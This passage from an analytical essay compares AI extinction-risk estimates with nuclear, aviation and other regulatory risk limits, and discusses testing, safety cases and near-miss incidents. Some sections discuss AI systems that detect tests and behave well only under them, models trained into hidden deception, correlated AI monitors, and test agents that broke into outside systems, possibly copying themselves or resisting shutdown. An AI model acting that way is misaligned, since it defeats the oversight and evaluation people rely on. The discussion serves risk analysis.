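| 1 in 10,000, unacceptable above this (UK) | Plant-year | Death of a member of the public | Each person exposed | Koessler and colleagues |
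| 1 in a million, broadly acceptable below this (UK) | Plant-year | Death of a member of the public | Each person exposed | Koessler and colleagues |
| 1 in a billion | Flight-hour | One failure condition that would normally destroy the aircraft | Passengers and crew | FAA |
| No single limit for medicines | Course of treatment | Side effects, weighed against benefits | Patients who take the drug | General practice of drug regulators |

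### Converting a 10% risk

Suppose AI has a 10% chance, the low end of Geoffrey Hinton's range, of killing everyone in the next ten years. To compare this with the British limits we need a yearly figure. If the risk r is the same every year, then the chance of surviving all ten years is (1 − r)^10 = 0.9, so

r = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%.

Extinction caused by AI would kill everyone, so each person's chance of dying from it is the same as the chance that it happens. We can therefore compare the 1.05% directly with the limits on the risk to one member of the public. It is about 100 times the level that British regulators call unacceptable, and about 10,000 times the level they call broadly acceptable. Around 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or about 0.75%, die each year, so on these assumptions the average person would be more likely to die from AI this year than from all other causes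 combined.

There are about 87,660 hours in ten years, so the hourly risk is about 1.2 in a million, which is 1,200 times the aviation limit. But the aviation limit covers one failure condition in one aircraft, while the 10% covers every way AI might kill everyone. A fairer comparison would be with the allowance for all of an aircraft's systems, which is one in 10 million per hour. The AI risk is 12 times that allowance.

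The closest match is the British regulators' starting figure of one severe accident per million flight-hours from all causes. A 10% risk from AI is slightly higher than the risk of putting everyone on Earth aboard one 1960s airliner with that accident rate and flying it continuously for ten years.

The comparison changes a lot if the risk is smaller or spread over a longer time. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% covered the 78 years to 2100.

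| Chance of extinction from AI | Per year | Compared with UK upper limit | Compared with UK lower limit | Compared with aviation limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% over ten years | 1.05% | 105 times | 10,500 times | 1,200 times |
| 10% over a century | 0.11% | 11 times | 1,050 times | 120 times |
| 3% over 78 years | 0.039% | 3.9 times | 390 times | 45 times |
| 0.38% over ten years | 0.038% | 3.8 times | 380 times | 43 times |
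| 0.1% over ten years | 0.01% | Equal | 100 times | 11 times |
| 0.38% over 78 years | 0.005% | Half | 49 times | 6 times |

A 10% risk is far above the British upper limit even if spread over a century. The superforecasters' estimate is below that limit, but well inside the range where an operator would still have to reduce the risk wherever reasonably practicable.

That duty would be demanding. A risk of 0.005% a year to 8 billion people amounts to about 390,000 expected deaths a year. A safety measure that cut the risk by a hundredth would prevent about 3,900 of them, worth nearly £8 billion a year at £2 million per death prevented. For a 10% risk over ten years, the same proportional reduction would be worth about £1.7 trillion a year. Someone who trusts the superforecasters can therefore accept the British framework and still think AI companies should spend very large sums on safety.

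All of these figures depend on treating a person's credence as a calculated accident rate, which is open to dispute, and on assuming that an AI catastrophe kills everyone. If half of the 10% consists of futures in which people lose control of society but survive, each person's risk of death is half as large, and no nuclear or aviation limit covers the loss of control.

### Limits on large disasters

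The limits on individual risk treat a thousand separate deaths the same as a thousand deaths in one event. Many regulators think the single event is worse, so they also limit societal risk, the chance that one event kills many people.

Countries differ widely on how much risk of an accident with many deaths is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million a year, in Britain for the transport of dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion a year, in Switzerland for tunnels and fixed installations. People could pick the Swiss figure to argue that AI companies take too much risk or the British one to defend them, much as they pick reference classes to suit their forecasts.

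Dutch nuclear regulators use a formula. The yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 × N people may be at most

10⁻⁵ / N².

The yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 people can be at most 1 in 100,000. The limit falls a hundredfold each time the death toll grows tenfold, to 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths.

If we extend the formula to 8 billion deaths, N is 800 million and the limit is about 1 in 64 billion trillion a year. Dividing by N instead of N² gives a limit of 1 in 80 trillion a year, but would treat one accident with 1,000 deaths as no worse than a hundred accidents with 10 deaths each. No company could show that its product met either limit, and the risk from natural hazards may well exceed both. The Dutch regulators were thinking of accidents at power plants, and their formula needn't be sensible for 8 billion deaths just because it is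 sensible for 1,000.

But using only the individual limits seems too lenient. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 would just meet the British upper limit, yet it would give humanity about a 1% chance of extinction every century. Limiting extinction risk to Starr's design target of 1 in 100 million a year would reduce the chance over a century to about 1 in a million. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, or about a million times that yearly target.

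### Proposals for a limit on AI risk

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from their systems would be intolerable without adequate precautions. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union also said they would define such thresholds (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). The companies did not have to express their thresholds as probabilities.

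The policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by then used capability thresholds. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving real help to a person building a biological weapon, that triggers extra safety measures. Companies can test whether a model has reached a threshold, but this doesn't measure how likely a disaster is. A model that could help a terrorist is more dangerous if a million people can use it than if only fifty vetted scientists can, even though its capabilities are the same.

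Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI therefore want companies and regulators to define risk limits as well. A company might decide, for example, that releasing a model must not raise the yearly chance of a major biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points. It would then estimate which capabilities could lead to such an attack, how many people might try, and what safeguards would keep the increase below the limit, and use the answers to set its capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues don't say what the limit should be.

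They list several advantages of setting a limit in advance. A company that has just spent heavily on training a model has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, and a limit set beforehand makes this harder. Companies can also choose the cheapest way to meet the limit. And if regulators apply the same limit to cyberattacks and biological attacks, companies can't spend heavily on preventing one while neglecting the other.

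The main objection to risk limits is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. A strict limit would also tempt companies to produce low estimates, which is easier the more uncertain the subject is. Koessler and colleagues accept this and recommend that, for now, risk limits inform decisions but not settle them. They also suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate experts to judge each step towards a disaster. An expert who only estimates how likely terrorists are to obtain a virus, for example, may find it harder to skew the final estimate.

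A limit must also specify which risks it covers. US regulators used to allow rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. If a regulator gave each AI company its own limit of 0.1% a year, ten companies could all comply and together create a risk of about 1% a year.

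Marginal risk, the risk a new system adds to a chosen baseline, has a similar problem. A company might argue that its model adds almost no risk because a competitor is about to release one that is just as dangerous. If every company counts its competitors' models as part of the baseline, each can honestly report a tiny marginal risk while the total keeps growing. Koessler and colleagues point out this danger but leave the choice of baseline open.

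In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they would lose control of superintelligent AI. He named it after Arthur Compton, a physicist who had assessed the chance that the first atomic bomb test would set fire to the atmosphere. Publishing such estimates would make companies easier to compare, and Tegmark hoped that agreement between them would build support for international safety rules. But a Compton constant doesn't limit how much risk a company can take, so a company could calculate 10%, carry on, and still have done what he asked.

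Regulators have mostly described acceptable AI risk in words rather than numbers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable", but gives no probability. Raman and colleagues recommend setting limits with a margin of safety, to allow for errors in the estimates, but they don't say which outcomes should be off limits either.

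At a 2025 summit in Paris, experts from the nuclear, aviation and AI industries discussed why numerical risk limits for AI are hard to set. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some said that AI systems are too new, change too quickly and have too many uses for anyone to copy a limit like aviation's. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) still describe a lack of stable scientific consensus, which they attribute to the pace of change.

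The reply about nuclear power seems correct but incomplete. Starr and the Concorde regulators set useful limits using crude data and round numbers, but they had accident records to start from, and engineers could calculate whether a design met the limit. An AI regulator could set a limit now, but would find it much harder to check whether a company had complied.

Waiting also has a downside, because many industries got their safety rules only after a disaster. Behrens and Özcan give the example of American dams. Congress passed a law on the safety of federal dams in 1978, after several failures, including the collapse of Idaho's Teton Dam in 1976. Survivors can write better rules after a dam failure, but nobody could do so after human extinction.

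### How much risk could the benefits justify?

Koessler and colleagues think a risk limit should be looser when the benefits are greater. International shipping regulators have tried to quantify this. They estimated aviation's benefit per death, measured by airline revenue, and applied the same ratio to ships. This would be hard to do for AI, because a company's revenue may be a poor measure of its benefits to society. For example, if an AI system discovers a law of physics, everyone can use it without paying.

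Starr's results don't give a usable ratio either. If AI were ten times as beneficial as electricity, society would accept 1,000 times the risk under his third-power rule, 10 times under the proportional relationship that Otway and Cohen found for miners, and a million times under the sixth power.

Counting lives gives a more direct comparison. Suppose superhuman AI would prevent a third of the world's 60 million yearly deaths by curing diseases. Without it, 20 million more people would die each year. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, as many as the cures would prevent in forty years. Someone who expects the cures to keep coming for centuries may think the risk is worth taking.

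But companies could build the same AI later and more safely. The 20 million lives lost in a year of delay are 0.25% of 8 billion, so waiting a year would save lives on balance if researchers could use the time to bring the risk from 10% to below 9.75%. If the risk were only 0.1%, no amount of safety research could justify a year's delay on these numbers. The case for going ahead quickly therefore depends on the benefits being large, and on either the risk being low or delay doing very little to reduce it. People who also care about the generations who would never be born would accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk.

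The usual objection is that most of the people exposed to the risk haven't agreed to it. Nobody can opt out of human extinction the way a cancer patient can refuse a dangerous drug or a nervous flyer can take the train. If Starr was even roughly right that people accept much larger risks when they choose them, an AI risk that falls on everyone should face a stricter limit than one that falls only on an AI company's staff.

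One reply is that nobody asks every neighbour of a nuclear plant for permission either. Requiring everyone's consent would block nearly all technology. It could also rule out delaying AI, since people dying of diseases that AI might cure haven't consented to a delay. In practice, governments set limits on behalf of the public, and people can vote those governments out.

This answers the demand for unanimous consent, but it doesn't justify a company deciding for itself how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that society, not developers, should set the limits for AI. They cite Starr's view that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and elected decision-makers should judge whether to accept them. They consider talk of existential risk from AI speculative and worry mainly about unreliable AI in weapons and infrastructure, so one can agree with them about who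 should set the limits without believing in a 10% risk. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. But even a limit set by regulators in Washington would apply to companies whose systems could kill people in Nigeria, who have no vote in the United States.

Public attitudes are an imperfect guide to acceptable risk. James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, says in Broad and Metz's article *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process* that "we tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones." He gives the example of flying, which people see as more dangerous than driving although it is safer. He thinks AI worries people so much because they don't understand it or feel in control of it.

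This is a reason not to treat public alarm as evidence that the risk is large, and to be careful with limits based on risks that people already tolerate, such as driving, because they may tolerate them mostly out of habit. As people get used to working with AI every day, they may fear it less even if it is no safer.

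## Does the comparison with nuclear power and aviation hold?

Nuclear engineers estimate a reactor's annual chance of core damage, for example 1 in 10,000, from how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and they can check much of the calculation against the records of operating reactors. A 10% estimate that AI will kill everyone is usually a credence, a measure of how strongly someone believes it will happen. Some people conclude that comparing the two estimates makes no sense.

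They are right that the 10% figure is much less reliable, but a risk doesn't become smaller because nobody can calculate it. The uncertainty is a reason for caution, just as an engineer who can't work out how much weight an old bridge will bear has a reason to keep lorries off it.

### Who has to prove it

Other hazardous industries mostly expect the builder to show that a design is safe. The US Navy goes furthest. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a five-industry survey led by the research organisation SaferAI, the Navy's submarine safety programme requires measurements and test results before it certifies a submarine. It doesn't accept calculated probabilities as grounds for certification, because nobody can verify them. If a number is missing or doubtful, the builder therefore has to supply better evidence.

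*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies the same rule to AI. MIRI opposes building superintelligent AI in the near future, though the essay gives only its author's views. The author, who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil, writes that mature industries don't begin an operation unless they can show that it is safe enough. In a well-run refinery, the largest risk that managers routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death per year. The author uses a 2023 survey of AI experts to put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% to 10%, and concludes that a mature industry facing such a risk would stop work at once.

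The engineer concedes that this compares the total risk from a whole field with the yearly risk from one plant and leaves out AI's benefits. People also accept larger risks when they think the goal is worth it. NASA allows a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, and the actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1 in 100, but astronauts know the odds and volunteer.

A better objection is that young industries haven't followed the rule. The first systematic probabilistic study of reactor accidents appeared in 1975, nearly twenty years after commercial reactors started running. And if nobody knows how to prove that superhuman AI is safe, demanding proof amounts to banning it. The engineer accepts this, and wants an international agreement not to build superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Narayanan and Kapoor instead put the burden of proof on whoever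 wants to restrict AI.

Neither rule seems right for every system. Demanding proof of safety for a spelling checker would be absurd, but it would be reckless not to demand it for a machine that could plausibly kill everyone. Early reactors couldn't kill everyone, so building them without proof of safety is a weak precedent for building such a machine.

### How engineers calculate an accident rate

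Probabilistic risk assessment starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose a pipe carrying cooling water breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. The plant has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core alone, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. After the break there are two branches. On one, at least one pump starts and the core stays cool. On the other, neither starts and the core is damaged. If the pumps fail independently, the rate of core damage from this cause is

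1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million per reactor-year.

But perhaps the same mechanic services both pumps and sometimes makes the same mistake on each. If the second pump fails 1 time in 10 when the first has failed, the rate rises tenfold to 1 in a million, even though each pump is as reliable as before.

Engineers call this diagram an event tree. To get figures such as the pump's 1 in 100, they can use a fault tree, which starts from the failure and works backwards to causes such as a flat battery or a stuck valve. An assessment of a whole plant may add up thousands of sequences.

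Touzet and colleagues say the method gained influence after Three Mile Island, where several equipment failures and human mistakes combined. Analysts had struggled to predict such accidents with older methods, which checked a plant against a short list of severe accidents.

Regulators also kept the older fixed requirements. A nuclear plant must survive the break of a major cooling pipe even if the worst possible single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the most critical point of take-off, however rarely that happens. Touzet and colleagues found this mixture of calculated probabilities and fixed requirements in all five industries they surveyed, which also included finance and cybersecurity. A comparison based only on probabilities therefore leaves out the fixed requirements a reactor operator must meet. AI developers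 would find these even harder to meet than probabilistic ones, because they train a model on data instead of designing its inner workings, and so can't work out from its design how it will behave under the worst conditions.

### What the calculation needs and what AI offers

An event tree covers only the sequences that somebody thought of. This is manageable for a reactor, which does one job in one place. A general-purpose AI system does thousands of jobs for people its developer doesn't know, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a system may fail in ways that nobody included in the tree. Omitted sequences count as zero, which makes the estimate of total risk too low.

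The engineer also needs failure rates for the parts, which she can get by testing 1,000 valves and counting how many stick. Wisakanto and colleagues note that an assessor can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, but nobody can yet divide a neural network in a comparable way. For example, nobody has found a part that keeps a model honest, so nobody can look up how often such a part fails.

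AI safeguards may also not be independent of each other. Suppose a company uses one AI system to check another's actions, and each misses 1 dangerous action in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 in 10,000 gets past both. If they are copies of the same model, the second will probably miss whatever the first missed, and the figure stays close to 1 in 100. The two pumps that shared a mechanic had a similar problem, but copies of a model have more in common than the pumps did.

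Reactor designs change slowly, so experience with a design stays useful for decades. AI companies replace their models within months and often alter them before then. Wisakanto and colleagues write that, to an assessor trained on power plants, this is like modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

AI failures are easier to study than reactor meltdowns in one respect, because a developer can run the same model a million times from exactly the same starting point. Developers can therefore measure common, minor failures very well. But a long record of harmless mistakes by systems too weak to take over is little evidence of how a system strong enough to do so would behave.

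These differences make AI risk harder to estimate, but they don't show that a credence of 10% is too high or too low. Two others can make the comparison misleading.

The comparison can understate the worst case for AI. A reactor contains a known amount of fuel and an airliner holds a few hundred people, while the harm from AI has no such limit. The comparison can also overstate the danger of most AI systems. Almost any power reactor could suffer core damage, but most AI systems couldn't kill anybody, and a company that sells translation software has little in common with a reactor operator.

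The second difference is that a reactor has no aims, whereas an attacker looks for weaknesses. Touzet and colleagues give the example of someone who sends fraudulent emails and uses the failure of the first 100 to improve the next one. An assessor who treated each email as an independent trial would underestimate the chance that one eventually works. Computer security is a closer comparison in this respect, but a less encouraging one, because victims and attackers both tend to keep quiet about attacks and defenders' data soon go out of date.

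With AI, both the system and the person using it may be adversaries. The engineer writing for MIRI distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare that the driver discovers only when she needs it. Unlike a pump, a model can learn to pass inspections. If developers catch a model deceiving them in a test and train it until it passes, they may have made it honest, or they may have taught it to deceive in ways the test doesn't detect. The second outcome turns an evident failure into a hidden one.

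None of these differences is a reason to accept a larger risk from AI than from a power plant. Some people have proposed a looser standard, under which an AI system would be acceptable if it made mistakes no more often than the average person doing the same job. Khlaaf and Myers West reject this for systems that lives depend on, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. For example, software used in a thousand hospitals may make the same mistake in all of them on the same day, whereas tired doctors will make different mistakes.

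### How much testing can show

If nobody can calculate a failure rate from the parts, the obvious alternative is to test the whole system many times. Suppose it fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

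If a system runs for n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, we can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, and after 3,000, that it is below 0.1%. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a billion trials, the aviation figure, takes about three billion trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

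If each trial lasts an hour, one machine would need about 340,000 years to run them all. A million copies of an AI system running at once would need only about four months, so the number of trials alone doesn't make testing hopeless. A bigger difficulty is that nobody can run trials in which failure means a catastrophe. Testers have to look for a milder failure, such as an attempt to escape from a closed computer environment, and then guess how often that would lead to disaster.

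Aircraft makers can support a failure rate of about one in a billion hours without running three billion hours of tests, because they can combine parts that fail independently. If two backup systems each fail once in about 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Supporting the figure for each part takes roughly 95,000 hours of testing without a failure. The lack of independence matters so much for AI because it prevents a developer from multiplying a few modest test results into a very small probability.

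The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and even small differences between the two can matter. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite research in which minor changes in wording made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

A model that recognises tests breaks the assumption altogether. Volkswagen has already sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and limited pollution properly only during them. Suppose an AI system behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of them. A million trials without a failure then count as only about 10,000, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000. If it recognises every test, the trials give no evidence about how it behaves in use. Testers usually don't know how many tests, if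 any, the system recognises, so they can't correct for it. Wisakanto and colleagues note that people who attack models to find their faults have more trouble as the models get better at detecting tests.

Levy and Perl propose a way to certify AI systems with fewer trials. A public authority decides how often a system may fail and under what conditions, and a statistical tool then checks whether the system meets that limit. The tool makes many small random changes to an input, such as a photograph of a road, and each time records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It fits a bell curve to these scores and uses the curve to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the trials. On small networks for preventing aircraft collisions, the tool's estimates were within 1% of the exact values.

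This only works if the scores follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical adjustment. Levy and Perl say the scores don't always do so, and mention language models reading text with typing errors as a problem case. The certificate also excludes deliberate attacks. It might be quite useful for the automatic brakes in their case study, since rain and dirt on the camera aren't deliberate attacks, but it couldn't certify that a system won't deceive its developer.

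### Attempts to calculate AI risk

Wisakanto and colleagues keep the event trees and fault trees but do without exact probabilities. Assessors examine a system's abilities, its knowledge and its access to the outside world, and work out how each might lead to harm. They then place each pathway in a band for severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and in another for likelihood. If assessors disagree, they compare their reasons and take the highest reasonable estimate. This precaution is sensible but makes the results hard to compare with nuclear assessments, which aim for the most realistic figure.

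Bands avoid the false precision of a figure such as 3.7%, but they become very wide when an assessor combines them. Suppose the chance that a system has a dangerous ability is between 10% and 100%, the chance that somebody then misuses it is between 1% and 10%, and the chance that the misuse causes a disaster is also between 1% and 10%. Multiplying the three gives a range from 0.001% to 1%. If this were each person's yearly risk of death, it would run from a tenth of the British upper limit for nuclear plants to 100 times that limit. The assessors would know which step most needs investigating, but not whether the system was acceptable. The paper's tool was still a spreadsheet in early user testing when the paper appeared.

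SaferAI has gone further towards actual numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, first estimate the harm that criminals or terrorists would do without AI. Experts then estimate how much AI would add, given the hardest test problems it can solve. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, and calculate the yearly losses from each as

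attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

For example, if 100 gangs each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000, the yearly loss is $10 million. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the loss would rise about fivefold, to $51 million. An expert who overestimated each factor by half would also overestimate the loss about fivefold.

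In seven of the nine cases, modelled losses were higher with the best AI available in autumn 2025 than without AI. Losses were higher still with AI that could reliably solve every problem in the two sets of tests used. The two exceptions were spying by the most capable state groups and ransomware attacks on large companies, where AI seemed to reduce losses. This reduction may be partly an artefact of the method. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one case, and for the rest the researchers asked a language model to play five different experts. The simulated experts' answers suggested that clumsy AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but their ranges were also narrower than those in the original data, which lowered the average by leaving out rare, very costly attacks.

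The language model can be compared with human experts in only one case, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. The model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The final human and simulated estimates of the increase in losses could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts weren't entirely reliable either. One gave a figure that was a third of the starting value, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI was supposed to be.

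Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, and they don't model how defenders would respond. They publish the numbers so that experts can see where they disagree. This seems worthwhile for cybercrime, because if the model predicts ten times the losses and no such increase occurs, people can find out which factor was wrong. But the results measure dollars lost to hackers, so they aren't evidence for or against a 10% risk of extinction.

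### Why marginal risk is easier to estimate

The SaferAI figures are estimates of marginal risk, in this case how much AI adds to existing crime. Researchers like this approach because they can use what is already known about the baseline. If insurers and police have a rough idea of ransomware losses before AI, for example, researchers don't have to predict those losses from first principles.

The estimated increase in risk depends heavily on the baseline. Murray and colleagues measure from a world with little or no criminal use of AI, which stays fixed as AI improves. A company that measures from the previous generation of models finds a much smaller increase. If each new model raises a risk by 10% compared with the last, each release looks like a minor change, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times what it was, possibly without anyone having approved an increase of that size.

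There is hardly any baseline for the risk that people lose control of superhuman AI. Without such AI, the chance that it takes over is zero, so the marginal risk of the first such system is the whole risk, which the estimator still has to work out. Counting a competitor's system as part of the baseline doesn't help, because she then has to estimate how dangerous that system is. Marginal risk is therefore most useful for harms that people already do to each other, such as fraud and computer crime, and least useful for the outcomes that most p(doom) figures refer to.

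### Safety cases and borrowed words

British nuclear operators have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that can use any kind of evidence. This makes safety cases attractive for AI, which lacks reliable failure rates. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts: the conditions of use, the safety requirement, the argument that the system meets it, and the evidence for each step. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

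For current systems, Buhl and colleagues suggest arguing that a model isn't able to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Developers can support this with tests for dangerous abilities, but the argument fails once a model has them. Developers must then argue that their safeguards hold or that the model won't use its abilities to do harm, and nobody yet knows how to show this reliably.

An argument also becomes less certain as it depends on more claims. If a safety case depends on ten claims and the developer is 99% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 90%, assuming that mistakes in them are unrelated. To be 99.9% sure of the conclusion, the developer would have to be 99.99% sure of every claim, and few people are that sure of anything about how a large AI model works.

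People who set out to prove a system safe may also notice mainly the evidence that it is. Touzet and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who thinks engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe instead. They also point out that someone writing a safety case looks for enough evidence to support a conclusion, rather than listing everything that could go wrong. There is little research on whether safety cases prevent accidents in any industry, though Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners think they work.

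Khlaaf and Myers West's more basic complaint is that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over words such as "safety", "safety case" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults) without the agreed limits that made them meaningful. To a safety engineer, a system is safe if it doesn't harm the people and things around it beyond an accepted level. They argue that people in AI often use "safety" to mean how well a model follows human intentions, or even how capable it is. They call this "safety revisionism" and worry that it will help companies sell unreliable systems to armed forces that would once have rejected them.

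An engineer who calls a bridge "safe enough" means that it will carry a stated load with a stated margin. Without a stated load, she could say the same of almost any structure. An AI company that attacks its own model for a month, finds nothing terrible and calls the model safe may be in a similar position, because nobody has said how much risk is too much or how hard the testers had to try.

But it's possible to borrow the words and keep the limits. Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case sets a limit of less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. They offer it only as an illustration, and their sketch wouldn't show that any real model met the limit, but it does show what a company would have to fill in. The engineer at MIRI asks for much the same thing, a statement of the residual risk that remains after all precautions, and knew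 of no major AI company that had published one.

The engineer's own attempt also shows how hard this is. In the essay, the engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would make extinction ten to a hundred times less likely, and that a huge investment in research would reduce the risk by another factor of ten. Starting from 5%, that would leave a risk between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000. No event tree or failure rate supports these reductions, so the result is another credence, although other people can criticise each step.

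Ziosi and colleagues also find that emerging practice for the most capable AI systems often departs from established risk management, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. They distinguish problems that nobody knows how to solve from those where experts agree on the solution but companies haven't adopted it. This distinction helps in judging developers' excuses, because a developer that can't supply a failure rate for a model's honesty can still list the ways criminals might use the model.

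### Can break-ins serve as near-misses?

Reactor accidents are rare, so nuclear regulators also study near-misses, which they call accident precursors, and can learn from them long before a serious accident happens. In the earlier example, suppose the pipe breaks and one pump fails to start, but the other works, so nobody is hurt and the core is undamaged. With one pump already out, the chance of core damage was 1 in 10, so ten events like this are about as worrying as one damaged core.

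In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into outside organisations' computers while the companies were testing the agents' hacking skills. These incidents look like precursors because agents that were supposed to stay within a test got out and damaged other organisations' security, which means at least one barrier between an AI system and the outside world had failed.

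The rest of the event tree is missing. To say how close a break-in came to a catastrophe, we need to know what else would have had to go wrong. Suppose there are three more steps, such as the agent copying itself elsewhere, resisting attempts to shut it down and gaining control of something vital. If each has a 50% chance once the one before has happened, the break-in had a 1 in 8 chance of leading to a catastrophe, which is how the regulator measures closeness. If each has a 1% chance, the figure is one in a million. People who disagree about AI risk disagree about these steps, so they can draw opposite conclusions from the same incident.

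It also matters why the barrier failed. An agent told to attack a practice target may break into a real company because somebody mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. That is closer to a mechanic leaving a valve open than to a machine seeking power. If the agent had good reason to think the target was out of bounds and attacked it anyway, the incident is better evidence for the more worrying view. In both cases people discovered the break-in, and a record of detected break-ins can't show how many went undetected.

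The incidents can still help us judge between forecasters. Suppose that at the start of 2026 one person thought there was a 50% chance of such a break-in that year and another thought it was 2%. Someone who had trusted them equally should now think the first is 25 times as likely to have the better understanding of how AI agents behave. The same factor shouldn't be applied to their estimates of extinction, because a person who is right about break-ins may still be wrong about everything that would have to follow for extinction to happen. The break-ins also count somewhat against the view that AI is a normal technology, since they happened during testing rather than after deployment.

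Calculating an incident rate requires knowing how much a system was used as well as how many incidents occurred. Nuclear regulators know how many reactors are running and for how long, so they can tell whether near-misses are becoming more common per reactor-year. Outsiders know mostly about the break-ins by AI agents that a company or its victim made public, and they don't know how many hours the agents ran. If reported break-ins doubled next year, the agents might have become more dangerous, or companies might be running twice as many of them.

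## How accurate were the people who built other dangerous technologies?

AI developers know things about their systems that outsiders don't, but they also have money and reputations at stake. The same was true of the people who built earlier dangerous technologies, some of whom estimated the risks numerically. Those estimates form a separate reference class. We can use them to check how often builders' estimates were too low or too high, and by how much, rather than how often a technology caused a disaster.

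Most estimates of the chance that a technology would destroy the world can't be checked for accuracy, because the world's survival is almost as likely with a risk of 1% as with a risk of one in a million. The most useful cases for judging accuracy are machines that people ran often enough to see them fail.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost the crew twice, or about once every 68 flights. Challenger broke up after launch in 1986, and Columbia broke up on its return in 2003.

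The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

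The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% if the engineers had been right. The managers were almost certainly wrong, but two losses are compatible with any rate from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19, so we can't conclude that the engineers had exactly the right number.

The engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used thirty years of experience to estimate how dangerous the shuttle had been at each stage. Because NASA hadn't dealt with the main dangers, the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, the last of which ended in the loss of Challenger. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives Hamlin's figure for the first flight as 1 in 12. At that rate,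 NASA had about a 12% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss.

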